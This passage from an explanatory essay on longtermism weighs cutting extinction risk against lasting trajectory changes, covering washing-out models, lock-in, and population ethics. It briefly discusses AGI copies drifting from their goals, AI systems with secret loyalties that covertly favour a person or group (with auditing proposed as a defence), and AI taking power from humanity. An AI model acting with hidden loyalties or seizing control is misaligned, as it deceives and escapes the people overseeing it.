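or about 120 years of healthy life. To match the public health grant, *r* would have to be below about 0.000000012, which means one cancelling event every 83 million years.

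The result is very different if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. Value then grows roughly with the cube of time, so making *r* ten times smaller can make the grant 10,000 times as valuable. The safety grant wins if *r* is below about 0.000135, or less than one event every 7,400 years.

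| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Value of the safety grant if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

Nobody knows which row is right, and Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to rule out the favourable ones. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space and, given that they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million or less, the safety grant is worth at least 47 units. But this value depends on a one-in-a-million chance that the assumptions hold, on top of a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the grant makes any difference. Many people doubt that anyone should base decisions on such tiny probabilities, and Tarsney shares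 some of their unease.

But his estimate of the grant's effect is deliberately low. If $1 million cut the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the safety grant would be the better option even without space settlement, as long as *r* was below 0.006.

The model also covers changes to institutions and values. These can wash out because someone reverses them, or because others would have made the same change later. Suppose campaigners keep a country democratic. In each later year there is a 1 in 500 chance that a coup ends the democracy. If the campaigners had failed, there would have been a 1 in 100 chance each year that the dictatorship fell. The two rates add up:

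0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012.

The campaign therefore makes a difference for about 83 years on average, although the democracy itself lasts for about 500.

Tarsney suspects that *r* is considerably higher for institutions and values than for survival. Suppose a reform is as likely to succeed as the safety grant and worth as much for each year it lasts, but its *r* is 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The safety grant is then worth 1,000 times as much as the reform if humanity stays on Earth, and over 100 billion times as much if it settles space. Yet if the reform has a 1% chance of becoming as hard to reverse as extinction, it is worth about a hundredth as much as the safety grant in both cases. So the comparison depends much more on the chance of lock-in than on how long a typical reform lasts.

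### Survival alone

The claim that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade does not support Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the effects of a lasting tyranny, which Maxipok also aims to prevent, would fade too. Someone who accepts the claim should instead follow a narrower rule, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

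The two rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a billion-year future is worth 100 units, spread evenly over time, and a tyranny would make life worthless for 10,000 years before its effects disappeared. The tyranny would reduce the future's value by 0.001 units, a hundred-thousandth of the loss from extinction. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then do as much good as lowering the risk of tyranny by ten percentage points.

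A defender of Maxipok could reply that a tyranny that ends was never an existential catastrophe, since the definition requires a permanent loss. The two rules would then recommend the same actions, but only because extinction would be the one existential catastrophe left. Much current work to reduce existential risk would lose its justification. For example, Ord puts AI at the top of his list of risks in *The precipice*, but an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, and in that sense human-originating civilisation would survive.

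Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, also questions whether extinction is as permanent as it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On these estimates, another civilisation would take humanity's place about three times in four. Someone who expected the replacements to be just as good should therefore value preventing human extinction only a quarter as much as usual.

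Most people would probably expect an AI civilisation, and perhaps an alien one, to be worse than a human one. MacAskill points out that they are then comparing futures that all contain a civilisation, so they can't dismiss every other comparison of that kind as hopeless. They could still say that human futures resemble one another more than they resemble an AI's, which would make the differences between human futures smaller and harder to judge.

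### Why the future might settle down

Forethought lists three conditions that an effect must meet to answer the objection. It must be path-dependent, so that history could easily have gone another way. It must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future. These resemble the three tests for a trajectory change, except that someone must be able to tell in advance whether the change is for the better.

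Lock-in would meet the first two conditions, though writers define it differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines it as entering a state, or the pull of a state, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *What is lock-in?* collects other definitions, including a narrow one from the physicist Jess Riedel that requires a single supreme decision-maker whose values never change.

MacAskill prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This covers events that settle an outcome long before it arrives. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still affect how good the far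 future was. The definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree, since uncertainty can shrink by any amount.

History seems to be evidence against lock-in, because so little has lasted. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot.

Constant change doesn't prove that effects wash out, either. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get one step better or worse in each period, with equal probability. Someone who raises them from level 2 to level 3 also raises their expected level by one step at every later date, even though the values keep changing. Effects wash out when something pulls a society back towards the same level wherever it started. If half of the remaining gap closes in each period, less than a thousandth of the improvement is left after ten periods. Effects also wash out,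 but more slowly, if values can't go above a ceiling or below a floor.

MacAskill's main argument is that much of what causes change today may disappear. Rulers die, and they can't choose their successors' values or make institutions follow their wishes after their death. New technologies, natural disasters and foreign rivals also disrupt their plans. Advanced technology could remove many of these causes of change. At technological maturity, no major inventions would be left to disrupt the existing order.

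A commenter on the EA Forum version of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, puts the argument more simply, saying that technological, economic and demographic change causes much of the change in values and institutions. In the commenter's view, those causes will slow greatly after a burst of AI-driven growth and the settlement of space, so values and institutions will change more slowly too.

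The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that those causes account for nearly all social change. Christianity and Islam both spread when technology and the economy were changing very slowly by modern standards. Even slow change could also eventually end an effect. If values changed a thousand times more slowly than they do now, an effect that would have lasted a century might last 100,000 years, a tiny part of a billion-year future.

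### Institutions that AI enforces

For an arrangement to be permanent, something would have to actively keep it in place. MacAskill's main candidate, which he takes from *AGI and Lock-in*, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution. It then puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies may drift from their original goal as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original version to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead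 of relying on the Supreme Court.

Two countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty without either needing to dominate the world, if each could verify that the other's police and military AI would uphold it.

All this requires people to give an AGI the goal they intend, and the treaty would also require much better methods of understanding neural networks. Reloading the first version could reveal drift, but not a mistake that was there from the start. The constitution would also have to apply to situations its drafters never imagined, where an AGI that followed it faithfully might do things they would have hated. Such an outcome could still last, even though nobody had planned it.

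A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that people who lock themselves in "will lose to those who keep the ability to change". This is a serious problem for anyone with rivals, but a government that controls the whole world has none. Even with rivals, an AGI could keep the same aims while constantly improving its weapons and tactics. The objection is strongest against aims that take a lot of resources to pursue. Clarke and Whittlestone observe that without a high degree of cooperation, everyone must spend some of their resources on military and economic strength or be outcompeted, so a government that had committed to spending nearly everything on making its people happy might not survive for long.

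### Minds that stop changing

So far, death has limited how long anyone can hold power. Digital minds would not age and could copy themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop people from ageing.

Rulers who did die could design their successors to share their values, or design a whole population to approve of the regime. Such a dictatorship wouldn't need to watch its citizens, because none of them would want to rebel. Values could also become fixed in a free society. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end it.

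People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to remain certain of their faith forever, whatever the evidence. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove their loyalty to a party or cause.

The commenters on LessWrong think these technologies would make the world less stable. One compares them to faster evolution. Another says that people crave novelty, that editing this craving out of a human mind might not be safe, and that people who want to transform themselves want very different things. Immortal people would also have to keep adapting to new technology to stay in the elite, unless they could stop technology from advancing.

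These are good reasons to doubt that most people would choose to stop changing. But the share who have done so can keep growing, because the choice is irreversible and everyone else can still make it later. Suppose that in a population of immortals, 1% of those whose values can still change fix them permanently each century. About 10% will have done so after 1,000 years, and about 63% after 10,000. This assumes that people with fixed values don't lose their power or their lives to more adaptable rivals, so the objection about competition applies here too.

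### Territory in space

Power could also last if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to expect this of star systems. They are extremely far apart, and a target light years away is hard to hit. Defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to capture. If even a much stronger aggressor couldn't take a star system, its first owners might keep it indefinitely.

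The rules for the first division would then matter a great deal. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AGI. By his estimate, a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

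He concedes that defenders have never kept such an advantage for good. Castles and trenches protected them only until attackers found new weapons. He expects this pattern to end at technological maturity, when there are no more weapons to invent. But that would help defenders only if the final set of weapons favours them, and nobody can know today whether it will.

The second LessWrong commenter objects instead that messages can't travel faster than light, so distant settlements couldn't stay in close enough contact to keep one another from changing. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single culture could last across the galaxy. It is a weaker objection to a lasting division of territory, since each group could keep its star systems even if their cultures drifted far apart.

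But owners can keep their territory while their values change. A family can own the same farm for ten generations while its religion and politics change completely. A strong defence against outsiders also doesn't prevent a revolution at home. For the first division of space to shape how good the future is, something else must preserve the owners' values, or at least stop the owners from all drifting towards the same values.

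### Short-lived power that becomes permanent

A lasting regime can begin before any of these technologies exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures power for only ten years but uses that time to gain another 20, and AGI arrives in time to make the regime permanent. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose each period of power is twice as long as the last, starting with ten years. After 27 periods, the regime will have lasted more than a billion years. If the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all 27 is about 6%. But if the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

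Tarsney's model assumes a constant rate of cancelling events, partly for simplicity. MacAskill's argument implies that the rate for a regime could fall almost to zero as its rulers gained control. Past dictators have tried to secure their power, but old age, quarrels over succession and foreign armies have usually ended their rule. The argument therefore depends on the technologies arriving before the regime falls.

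Work from 2025 on AI-enabled coups describes how such a regime might begin. *Here Are The Pathways* discusses AI systems with secret loyalties, which would covertly try to give one person or group an advantage. It recommends auditing AI systems for such loyalties, protecting their training data from tampering and limiting surveillance. It describes the threat as newly formulated, with little empirical work so far.

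Something good could also have a lasting effect. MacAskill suggests that the American founding might turn out to be an example. The founders' liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States developed superintelligence first, and AGI then enforced institutions based on those values, choices made in 1787 could shape the far future.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread) by about a third. He thinks most of that reduction will come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He and Assadi also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

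The blog Cold Takes argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. A later post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists this possibility, known as lock-in, among the weakest parts of that argument. It calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it.

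These mechanisms make lock-in possible, but not necessarily likely. Even a modest probability, though, may be enough to make lock-in comparable in importance to extinction. If there is a 10% chance this century of a lock-in that would last as long as extinction, improving its outcome by 1% of the future's value would be worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points.

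### Lasting effects of unknown sign

That calculation assumes that people can tell what would count as an improvement. An effect can easily last without helping anyone. Tarsney notes, for example, that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be reasonably confident it will still be there in a million years. Effects that would matter enormously but might be either good or bad are more troubling.

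Suppose governments must choose between auctioning star systems and dividing them equally among countries. One rule would make the whole future 10% better than the other, but nobody has any idea which. Choosing either has no expected advantage, however long its effects last. If careful research gave people a 52% chance of picking the better rule, the expected advantage over picking the other one would be

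(0.52 − 0.48) × 10% = 0.4%

of the future's value. That is four times the cut-off for a grand challenge, so even slight knowledge could be extremely valuable. It would have to be real knowledge, however, and nobody will be around to check the answer after a billion years.

Tarsney thinks lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle than lack of power, because almost anyone could change the far future if they knew exactly what to do. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the true chances of every outcome of every action. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions that they would believe the rest.

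The evidence on forecasting is discouraging. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics approached chance at about five years ahead, though it remained somewhat better than chance. Tarsney cites a review that warns against drawing firm conclusions even about forecasts of ten years or more, and he knows of no comparable data on forecasts of more than a century.

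Some lasting effects are easier to judge than others. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator would also face little pressure to defend bad moral views in open debate. Both are reasons to expect a world dictatorship to be worse than the alternatives, even if nobody can predict what a particular dictator would do. Comparable reasons are much harder to find for choosing an auction over equal shares, or one set of decent values over another.

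People may also fail to notice when their choices become permanent, as in Greaves's case of a regime that only its inner circle knows is permanent. They could then lose the chance to improve a lock-in before they knew they had that chance.

This problem also applies to survival. Tarsney considers a civilisation that lasts but shifts between good and bad institutions or moral norms. Saving it would have a lasting effect, but the expected value of that effect might be close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. People who want to improve institutions can make the same reply, since it would also be a coincidence if two different constitutions had exactly the same expected value, but this doesn't tell them which constitution is better.

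### Minimal and expansive longtermism

The number of opportunities to improve the far future depends on how many effects both last and are predictably good or bad. Minimal longtermism, one of two views Greaves and Tarsney set out, holds that it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. This could be true even if nothing else people do predictably affects the far future.

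Expansive longtermism goes further, holding that many kinds of projects could greatly improve the far future, that effects on the far future largely determine the best choice in nearly every decision, and that both would remain true even if more than half of the world's income already went to such projects. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are considerably more speculative.

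They doubt that most reforms would last, but they find a few projects outside existential risk promising. One is patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money for future generations to spend on good causes. If a fund grows by 5% a year while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 3%, then after a century it can do nearly seven times as much good as it could today. With a 1% chance each year that someone seizes or wastes the money, the expected figure is still about 2.5 times. But hardly any fund would survive that risk for 10,000 years.

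If MacAskill is right about lock-in, worthwhile projects would also include work on AI-enforced institutions, limits on concentrated power and rules for settling space. That would support the first claim of expansive longtermism but not the other two, because many of these projects would be urgent only until the lock-in happened, and few people will ever be able to do work such as writing a constitution for an AGI.

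The claim about nearly every decision relies on what Greaves and Tarsney call the many levers argument. Economic growth, population, education and norms of tolerance probably all affect the far future a little, for better or worse, and almost every choice affects at least one of them. Someone who eats a nutritious breakfast may work slightly better and so add a little to economic growth. If the stakes are large enough, the effect on the far future could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

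Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive. If money spent on existential risk does only ten or a hundred times as much good as money spent on bed nets, the long-term effects of breakfast probably matter less than its immediate ones. Even if the stakes are astronomical, the person at breakfast would need to know whether faster growth is good or bad for the far future, and Greaves and Tarsney think it is unclear even whether it raises or lowers existential risk.

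How much to spend on the far future is just as uncertain. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the benefit of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the amount already spent, and that the world now spends about 0.001% of its income on existential risk. The best level of spending is then about 0.25% of world income if an extra dollar spent there does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much good. They report that some longtermists think the ratio is ten or less, while others think it is 10,000 or more.

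## How the comparison depends on population ethics and on bad futures

Almost every comparison so far has used the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Other views about what makes an outcome good can reverse the ranking. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, his comment on Ord's chapter, MacAskill notes that pessimism about the future favours work on improving its quality, while confidence in moral convergence favours work on survival. Quality also matters more if a large drop in the number of future people would not matter enormously, or if some other civilisation would use the same resources about as well. Survival also matters more if value has a low upper limit that almost every surviving civilisation would reach.

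### Totals and averages

Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 1. If humanity survives, another 900 billion people will live, each at 1.2, and the chance of survival is 80%. Project A raises that chance by one percentage point. Project B leaves it alone but makes everyone in the future 1% better off, at 1.212 instead of 1.2. On the total view, in billions of units, the projects are worth

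project A: 0.01 × 900 × 1.2 = 10.8

project B: 0.8 × 900 × 0.012 = 8.64.

Now rank outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The average is 1 if humanity dies out and 1.18 if it survives, and project B raises the second figure to 1.1908. The projects are then worth

project A: 0.01 × (1.18 − 1) = 0.0018

project B: 0.8 × (1.1908 − 1.18) = 0.00864.

Project A was better by a quarter before, but on the average view project B is almost five times as good. Survival adds 900 billion people, but they are only slightly better off than people in the past, so they barely raise the average. With the other numbers unchanged, A would be better than B on this view only if future people had a wellbeing above 5. If they were worse off than people in the past, survival would lower the average, and A would do harm on this view.

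The best reason for the total view is that a good life is good for the person who lives it, however many other people there are. The average view reflects the idea that quality of life matters more than the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine a world of 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. We could double everyone's wellbeing or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, doubling the wellbeing of existing people is better, however many new people we could create.

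The total view also implies that some alarming gambles are worth taking. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted in 2025, MacAskill returns to Common-sense utopia, this time confined to the solar system. Trading this utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction would double the expected total, but he thinks the trade would be wrong.

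The average view also has the strange consequence that adding miserable people can count as an improvement, provided they are less miserable than everyone else, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

It may also put survival first after all, because "everyone who ever lives" could include animals. Tarsney and Thomas make a deliberately low estimate that counts only mammals. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at a time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them die and are replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived so far. Most had short lives, so their average lifetime wellbeing may be close to zero. In the example, adding 317 billion beings at zero to both outcomes is enough to make A better than B again. Even if each mammal counts for less in proportion to its lifespan and number of brain cells, past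 mammals still count as about 23 trillion beings.

With so many other beings in the background, the average view behaves like a critical-level view, on which an extra person makes the world better only if their wellbeing is above a certain level. Here that level, *c*, is the average wellbeing of the background population. Project A is then worth 9 × (1.2 − *c*) and project B is still worth 8.64, so A is better if *c* is below 0.24. If most of the background population are wild animals with wellbeing near zero, ensuring survival is the better project. If most are members of flourishing alien civilisations, *c* might be above 1.2, in which case human survival would make the universe worse.

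Someone could refuse to count beings whom nobody can now affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why we should improve the part of the universe we can affect if doing so makes the whole universe worse. Some philosophers adopt a positive critical level directly, to avoid ranking vast populations with lives barely worth living above smaller, happier ones, as the total view can. For them, too, B is better if the level is above 0.24.

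### Whether a better future is better for anyone

In his thesis, Beckstead (2013) counted person-affecting views among the strongest objections to his argument. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill describes them as views on which "we care about making lives good but not about making good lives". On these views, it is no loss if people never exist, because they don't miss out on anything.

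*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) concedes that the argument for preventing extinction depends on controversial views about population. It offers improving the future as a safer basis for concern about the long term. If a large population of roughly the same size will exist either way, then on nearly every plausible view it is better for those people to have better lives.

However, almost any action that affects the far future also changes who will live in it. Even helping somebody across the road can do this. Some generations after a new constitution is adopted, the population would consist of entirely different people than if it had never been adopted. If project B succeeds, the people who live at 1.212 are not the people who would have lived at 1.2. None of them is better off because of B, since without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.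 Similarly, a permanent tyranny does not make its later subjects worse off than they would otherwise have been, if their lives are worth living.

A person-affecting view can therefore undermine the case for smaller trajectory changes as well as the case for preventing extinction. The extent depends on how the view compares outcomes with different people. On narrow versions, such outcomes can't be compared, so the tyranny doesn't count as worse. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow versions for that reason. Wide versions match each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other. Project B then gives 900 billion people 0.012 units more than their counterparts, so its expected benefit is still 8.64 billion units, while Project A gives future people no benefit.

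Project A does help people alive now. If there are eight billion of them, cutting the risk of sudden extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million from an early death. If each would otherwise lose half a life at a wellbeing of 1, that is worth 0.04 billion units. On a wide view, B is still far better. On a narrow view, A may well be better, because B makes no particular person better off if its benefits come in the far future. These figures also assume that person-affecting views can use expected values, but *The Case for Strong Longtermism* notes that the usual formulations of these views don't cover risk.

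Neutrality, a related position, is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses it to argue that a small risk of extinction shouldn't outweigh everything else. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality has surprising effects when other things change too. Suppose Ann has a wellbeing of 3 and Ben has 4. Under neutrality, adding Carl at 1 makes the world neither better nor worse. Putting all three at 3 would then be an improvement, since it raises the total from 8 to 9 and makes everyone equal. So this last world can't be worse than the original, even though Ben has lost a unit of wellbeing.

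Adding people can cancel gains in the same way. If we start with Ann and Ben both at 3, then by similar reasoning, raising Ben to 4 and adding Carl at 1 doesn't make the world better. Steele finds this more disturbing. World peace followed by trillions of excellent lives might be no better than extinction, even though peace would enormously benefit people alive today. Project B adds nobody, so it avoids this problem if we compare populations of the same size by their total wellbeing.

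Even people who agree that B makes the world better may deny that anyone has a duty to support it. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes Hiroko, a woman with a mild infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Suppose blindness makes a life somewhat worse. Many people who reject the total view still accept Parfit's principle that, when two outcomes contain equal numbers of people, the one with higher average wellbeing is better. By that principle, the outcome is better if Hiroko waits.

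Mogensen doubts that Hiroko must wait. If this were her only chance to conceive, she could permissibly have the blind child instead of no child. She could also permissibly have no child instead of a sighted one. It is then unclear why it would be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one. Mogensen admits that permissions don't always combine in this way, so the argument isn't a proof, but it leaves anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait with the burden of explaining why.

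Far more is at stake in humanity's future than in one child's eyesight, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that stakes this high tend to outweigh other moral considerations. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko faced the same choice repeatedly, the total difference in value could become as large as we like, yet it would presumably still be permissible for her not to wait. He also cites a well-known case in which a man trapped in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him however many viewers would miss part of the match. If they are right, even a very large sum of benefits doesn't always settle what we ought to do.

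### Futures worse than extinction

At the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes, but said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Others are pessimistic mainly because of what humans do to animals.

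Their case depends partly on how bad those animals' lives are. Mogensen notes that the United States produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Many people think these chickens' lives are not worth living, because the birds grow so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying in dirty litter. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, noting that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter.

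Populations of wild land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% in 40 years. On the total view, that is a loss if those animals would have had good lives. On a view with a positive critical level, it could be a gain even then, because adding lives that are only slightly good makes the world worse.

Another reason for pessimism is the idea that suffering demands a response in a way that missing happiness does not. In a note to *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that survival leads to a terrible future, in which 900 billion people each have a wellbeing of −2. Otherwise they each have 1.2, as before. Suppose also that project B now raises every future person's wellbeing by 0.012 instead of 1%, because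 making a negative number 1% larger in size would make things worse.

| Weight on negative wellbeing | Expected value of survival (billions) | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 792 | 7.92 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 252 | 2.52 | 11.2 |
| 10 | −828 | −8.28 | 16.4 |

At a weight of 10, preventing extinction does harm in expectation, while improving the future is worth almost twice as much as at a weight of 1. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* makes the same point using the example of a ruler who hands permanent control of society to an AI with the ruler's aims. In that example, a civilisation will exist for a very long time either way, so making it less bad is worthwhile even if it would have been better for it never to exist.

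Improving the future can also make survival worth protecting. If a reform cut the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 5%, survival would be worth 126 even at a weight of 10, and project A would do good again. Still, MacAskill suspects that making good futures better usually deserves priority over preventing vast suffering. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks effective ways to reduce the worst risks are hard to find.

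The most extreme view, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering, and critics object that it would favour painlessly killing everyone. But not everyone who gives suffering priority welcomes extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that a principle about suffering can be part of a wider theory that recognises other values. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who defends the idea that an empty world could be better, rejects violence and considers only peaceful means such as having no children.

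On a milder view, adding miserable lives is bad but adding happy ones is neutral. Mogensen shows that this view need not favour extinction, even though some future lives will surely be miserable. Adding two people with a wellbeing of 1 is neutral, so it doesn't make the world worse. Changing their wellbeing to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, because one person gains twice as much as the other loses. So a world with the miserable person and the very happy one need not be worse than a world with neither.

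Greaves observes that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad can still regard a lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe. But they need a benchmark other than extinction. If survival adds nothing, her condition would count any loss, however small, as an existential catastrophe. If survival is worth −828 and the threshold α is 50%, it would count even an event that improved the future by 100. People with this view could instead compare the tyranny with the lives people would have had in a free society.
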